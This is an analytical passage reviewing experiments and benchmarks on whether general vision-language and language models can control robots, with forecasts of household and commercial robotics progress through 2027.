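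Zhang and colleagues tested nine general models on three simulated benchmarks. Pretraining mattered, because performance fell sharply on two of them, Calvin and SimplerEnv, when they trained models from scratch. But stronger general models were not reliably better at controlling robots.

| General model | Parameters | Calvin: average tasks completed out of 5 | SimplerEnv: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
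| Kosmos-2 | 1.7 billion | 3.1 | 60% |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 2.1 billion | 4.1 | 49% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 8.8 billion | 4.0 | 58% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 31.1 billion | 4.1 | 45% |

On Calvin, models that were better at answering questions about pictures also tended to be better at controlling the robot. The other two benchmarks, SimplerEnv and Libero, showed no apparent relationship. The smallest of the nine models did best on SimplerEnv and the largest did worst.

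A more elaborate movement network didn't help much either. Zhang and colleagues tested a modified version of π0, a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence built on the general model PaliGemma. On Calvin, this version completed 3.51 tasks on average, the same as PaliGemma with only the small network added.

*AVA-VLA* (2025) includes a similar swap on the hardest part of Libero. Replacing a seven-billion-parameter language model with a half-billion-parameter one lowered an existing robot model's success rate only from 90.0% to 89.4%. Starting from a model already trained on robot data raised the success rate to 94.5%.

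The vision encoder seems to be the weak point. When Zhang and colleagues froze it during robot training, the success rate of one Qwen model on SimplerEnv fell from 48% to 24%. Freezing the part that represents words had little effect. To test whether the encoder did poorly only because the benchmark uses computer graphics, they first trained another model to predict robot movements from real camera images, then kept its encoder fixed. The final success rate rose from 28% to 46% if the encoder had been free to learn in that first stage, but stayed at 28% if only the language part had learned.

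A model can apparently recognize a carrot without representing its position and edges in the way needed to grasp it. *Look Before Acting* (2026) similarly found that a vision model that captures fine spatial detail suited precise manipulation better than one trained to match images with captions.

Zhang and colleagues found that teaching models about space did not close this gap. They gave the models extra training in pointing to locations, judging distances and answering questions about robot recordings. The models got better at these exercises, in one case by 60%, but afterwards they controlled the robot no better, and mostly slightly worse. This resembles the separation between factual knowledge and practical skill in people.

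General ability helps more when a robot mainly has to decide what to do. In *VIMA-Bench*, a simulated test, the model chooses which objects to move and where, and ready-made routines carry out the movement. *Confusion-Aware In-Context-Learning for Vision-Language Models in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports that the success rate on one VIMA-Bench task rose from 69% with a small open model to 92% with GPT-4o.

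These experiments are weak evidence about the most capable systems, because Zhang and colleagues used fairly small models and no physical robots. Some of the difficulty may also come from how developers ask a general model to move a robot. A model that has never trained on robot data can't predict how a string of numbers will move a particular gripper. In *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026), researchers described the available movements to pretrained models in terms the models could already reason about. The models could then handle objects without any training on robot movements, though some tasks still required that training.

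### Language models in charge of robots

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, October 2025) tested whether language models could make good decisions for a robot when they didn't have to control its detailed movements. Researchers at Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in practical settings, had models use a small wheeled robot for household deliveries, such as passing someone the butter. People at a computer also steered the robot, using the same controls as the models.

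In tests using a robot, people generally did much better than the models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. DIGITIMES lists search, navigation, visual understanding and social interaction among the skills tested. Poor dexterity can't explain the result, since the robot had no hands. The models did badly at parts of physical work that would be classed as cognitive under most definitions.

Andon Labs later tested 15 models on flying a drone through an office to find and follow a person. Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* divides the task into five parts and compares the models with programs that Andon Labs' staff wrote with the help of coding agents. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched or beat those programs on four parts in at least one of ten simulations, but its average score did so on only three. Its score for turning video into a map of the office was about 47% of the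 program's. On the real drone, it flew into a wall that it had mistaken for a doorway.

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* tested whether newer models could control a whole body. The ten tasks used a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model got five practice attempts per task and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra, the latest version of OpenAI's model, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43.

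The results varied widely by task. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. Every model walked to its destination without trouble. But the models got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and they didn't get any laundry into the washing machine.

This comes close to testing whether a general system can learn physical skills quickly. The answer depends on the task, since five attempts were enough for the piano but far too few for the laundry. Having a person control the same simulated robot would show how much its hands limit its performance. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) describes a different humanoid, made by Figure, that was trained to load a dishwasher and does so about 40% more slowly than a person. However, it handles only the larger items,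 and Figure has not shown it working in a new kitchen.

Language models now do better than software built specifically for robots, at least on benchmarks. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many tests into an index, on which GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 rank first and second, ahead of every dedicated robot model.

Language models are still slow and expensive at controlling robots. On the hardest tasks in RoboDojo-RC, a benchmark that uses real robots, the best model succeeded in one in ten attempts. Each success cost about $115 and took 30 minutes, including the failed attempts, or roughly $11.50 and three minutes per attempt.

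Playground also compared 21 language models' ratings with their scores on 13 coding benchmarks. Models that were better at coding usually controlled robots better too, with a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that a model's general ability is a poor predictor of how good a robot it will produce. The results probably differ because Zhang and colleagues' models had to output movements directly, whereas Playground's wrote programs to control the robot. A program lets a model calculate where a cup is and check whether it has moved, so reasoning can make up for some missing physical skill.

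### Programming robots and doing robotics research

A general model could also help with robotics research by writing programs, even if it never became good at controlling robots itself. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight staff members who were not robotics experts worked in two teams to program a robot dog to fetch beach balls. The team with access to Claude took about half as long as the team without it. In a second part of the project, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) let Claude Opus 4.7 work alone. It finished four tasks in under ten minutes that had taken the faster team about three hours, but it couldn't push the ball home accurately.

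A researcher with more robotics experience did write a program that fetched the ball, so the robot dog's hardware was not the obstacle. Ilie and colleagues note that they didn't test low-level control, such as writing the software that moves the dog's legs. They attribute Claude's progress to general scaling, without a concerted effort to improve its robotics.

This gives some support to the view that robotics follows from cognition, but connecting sensors and writing a ball detector are routine engineering. Li and colleagues' work on robot hands is closer to the research that an AI would have to do. Their idea was to specify where an object should go and let the controller find out how to get it there. They trained the controller in about 62,000 simulated environments at once. Comparing it with the three existing teleoperation methods took 420 attempts with a real hand. Inference Magazine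 expects this kind of slow physical testing to hold back automated research.

None of these experiments tests whether an AI could do such research from start to finish, much less whether millions of copies could solve robotics in a few years. That prediction is about systems more capable than the ones researchers have studied. The predictions about direct control and fast learning are also about future systems, but current models can at least attempt the same tasks, so their progress is some evidence of whether those predictions are right. If GPT-6.2 Astra learns to load a washing machine from a few practice attempts, that will be good evidence that AGI can do it too, although a failure wouldn't prove that AGI can't.

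### The pace of progress in cognition and robotics

From the summer of 2025 to the summer of 2026, robots' physical skills improved much more slowly than AI's cognitive abilities. By Playground's measure, the odds that the best robot-control system would outscore a fixed rival rose 2.4-fold between August 2025 and August 2026. Robots made no measurable progress on tasks that require precision. During the same period, Claude went from being unable to do the Project Fetch tasks alone to doing most of them in minutes.

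Robotics then sped up, with the odds rising more than ninefold overall and 21-fold on precision tasks in the three months to November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra raised the odds about fivefold within eight days, so the new trend depends heavily on two models. On five older benchmarks that Playground also tracks, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43%.

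Playground's data suggest an explanation other than general ability crossing a threshold, which would be strong evidence that robotics follows from cognition. Even after accounting for coding ability and general intelligence scores, GPT-6.2 Astra rated 362 points above the trend from earlier models, or about eight times the odds. Claude Fable 5.2 was 186 points above the trend, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon stayed close to it despite being much better at coding than its predecessor.

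According to Playground, some companies have probably started to train their general models specifically to control robots, although its public results can't confirm this. If so, physical skill doesn't come automatically with cognitive ability, which casts doubt on the strongest version of the assumption that robotics follows from cognition. It wouldn't refute the assumption as a whole, which is only that robotics needs no separate breakthrough, because a few months of extra training for an existing model hardly counts as one.

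Progress in homes is harder to measure because most success rates come from the companies that make the robots. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain judged that folding laundry and tidying bedrooms were the household tasks closest to practical use. Physical Intelligence reported a 95% success rate for folding T-shirts and shorts and 75% for harder items such as jeans, and its robot had folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. Its robots averaged about 52% on a set of more difficult tasks, such as using a key.

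Rivière and Denain found much less progress on cooking and assembly. No robot had attempted to make a complete pasta dish. Of their tasks, furniture assembly is the closest to assembling Metaculus's model Ferrari. In the best demonstration, a robot positioned planks while a person put in all the screws.

Robots do better in paid work when the task rarely changes. According to Rivière and Denain, Dyna Robotics machines folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% met the quality standard. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that the best warehouse picking systems succeed more than 99% of the time. These successes depend heavily on uniform towels and on warehouses designed around the robots, so they are weak evidence of general physical skill.

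Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already do three-quarters of physical job tasks in the US, mostly in limited settings. The estimate combines the abilities of many kinds of robots, including self-driving cars and warehouse machines, so it doesn't mean that any one system can do most physical work. Robots can do little of the work in nursing or general repair, even under highly controlled conditions.

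Anthropic also estimates that each year for the past 50 years, robots have become able to do about 2% of the physical work they couldn't do the year before. At that rate, halving the remaining quarter would take about 34 years. This forecast is reasonable if robotics continues to develop separately from general AI, but the historical rate is nearly irrelevant if robotics follows from cognition.

Robots are cheaper than people for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%.

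Playground's forecast for the hardest RoboDojo-RC tasks offers an earlier test. If the pace since September 2026 continues for a year, the best system will complete about nine in ten of them. At the average pace of the past two years, it will complete about a quarter. Optimistic predictions about robots have a poor record. In 1983, for example, a Wall Street analyst quoted by Bhamidipaty and colleagues said the real market for personal robots was ten years away. Unlike most such predictions, Playground's will be easy to check by the end of 2027.
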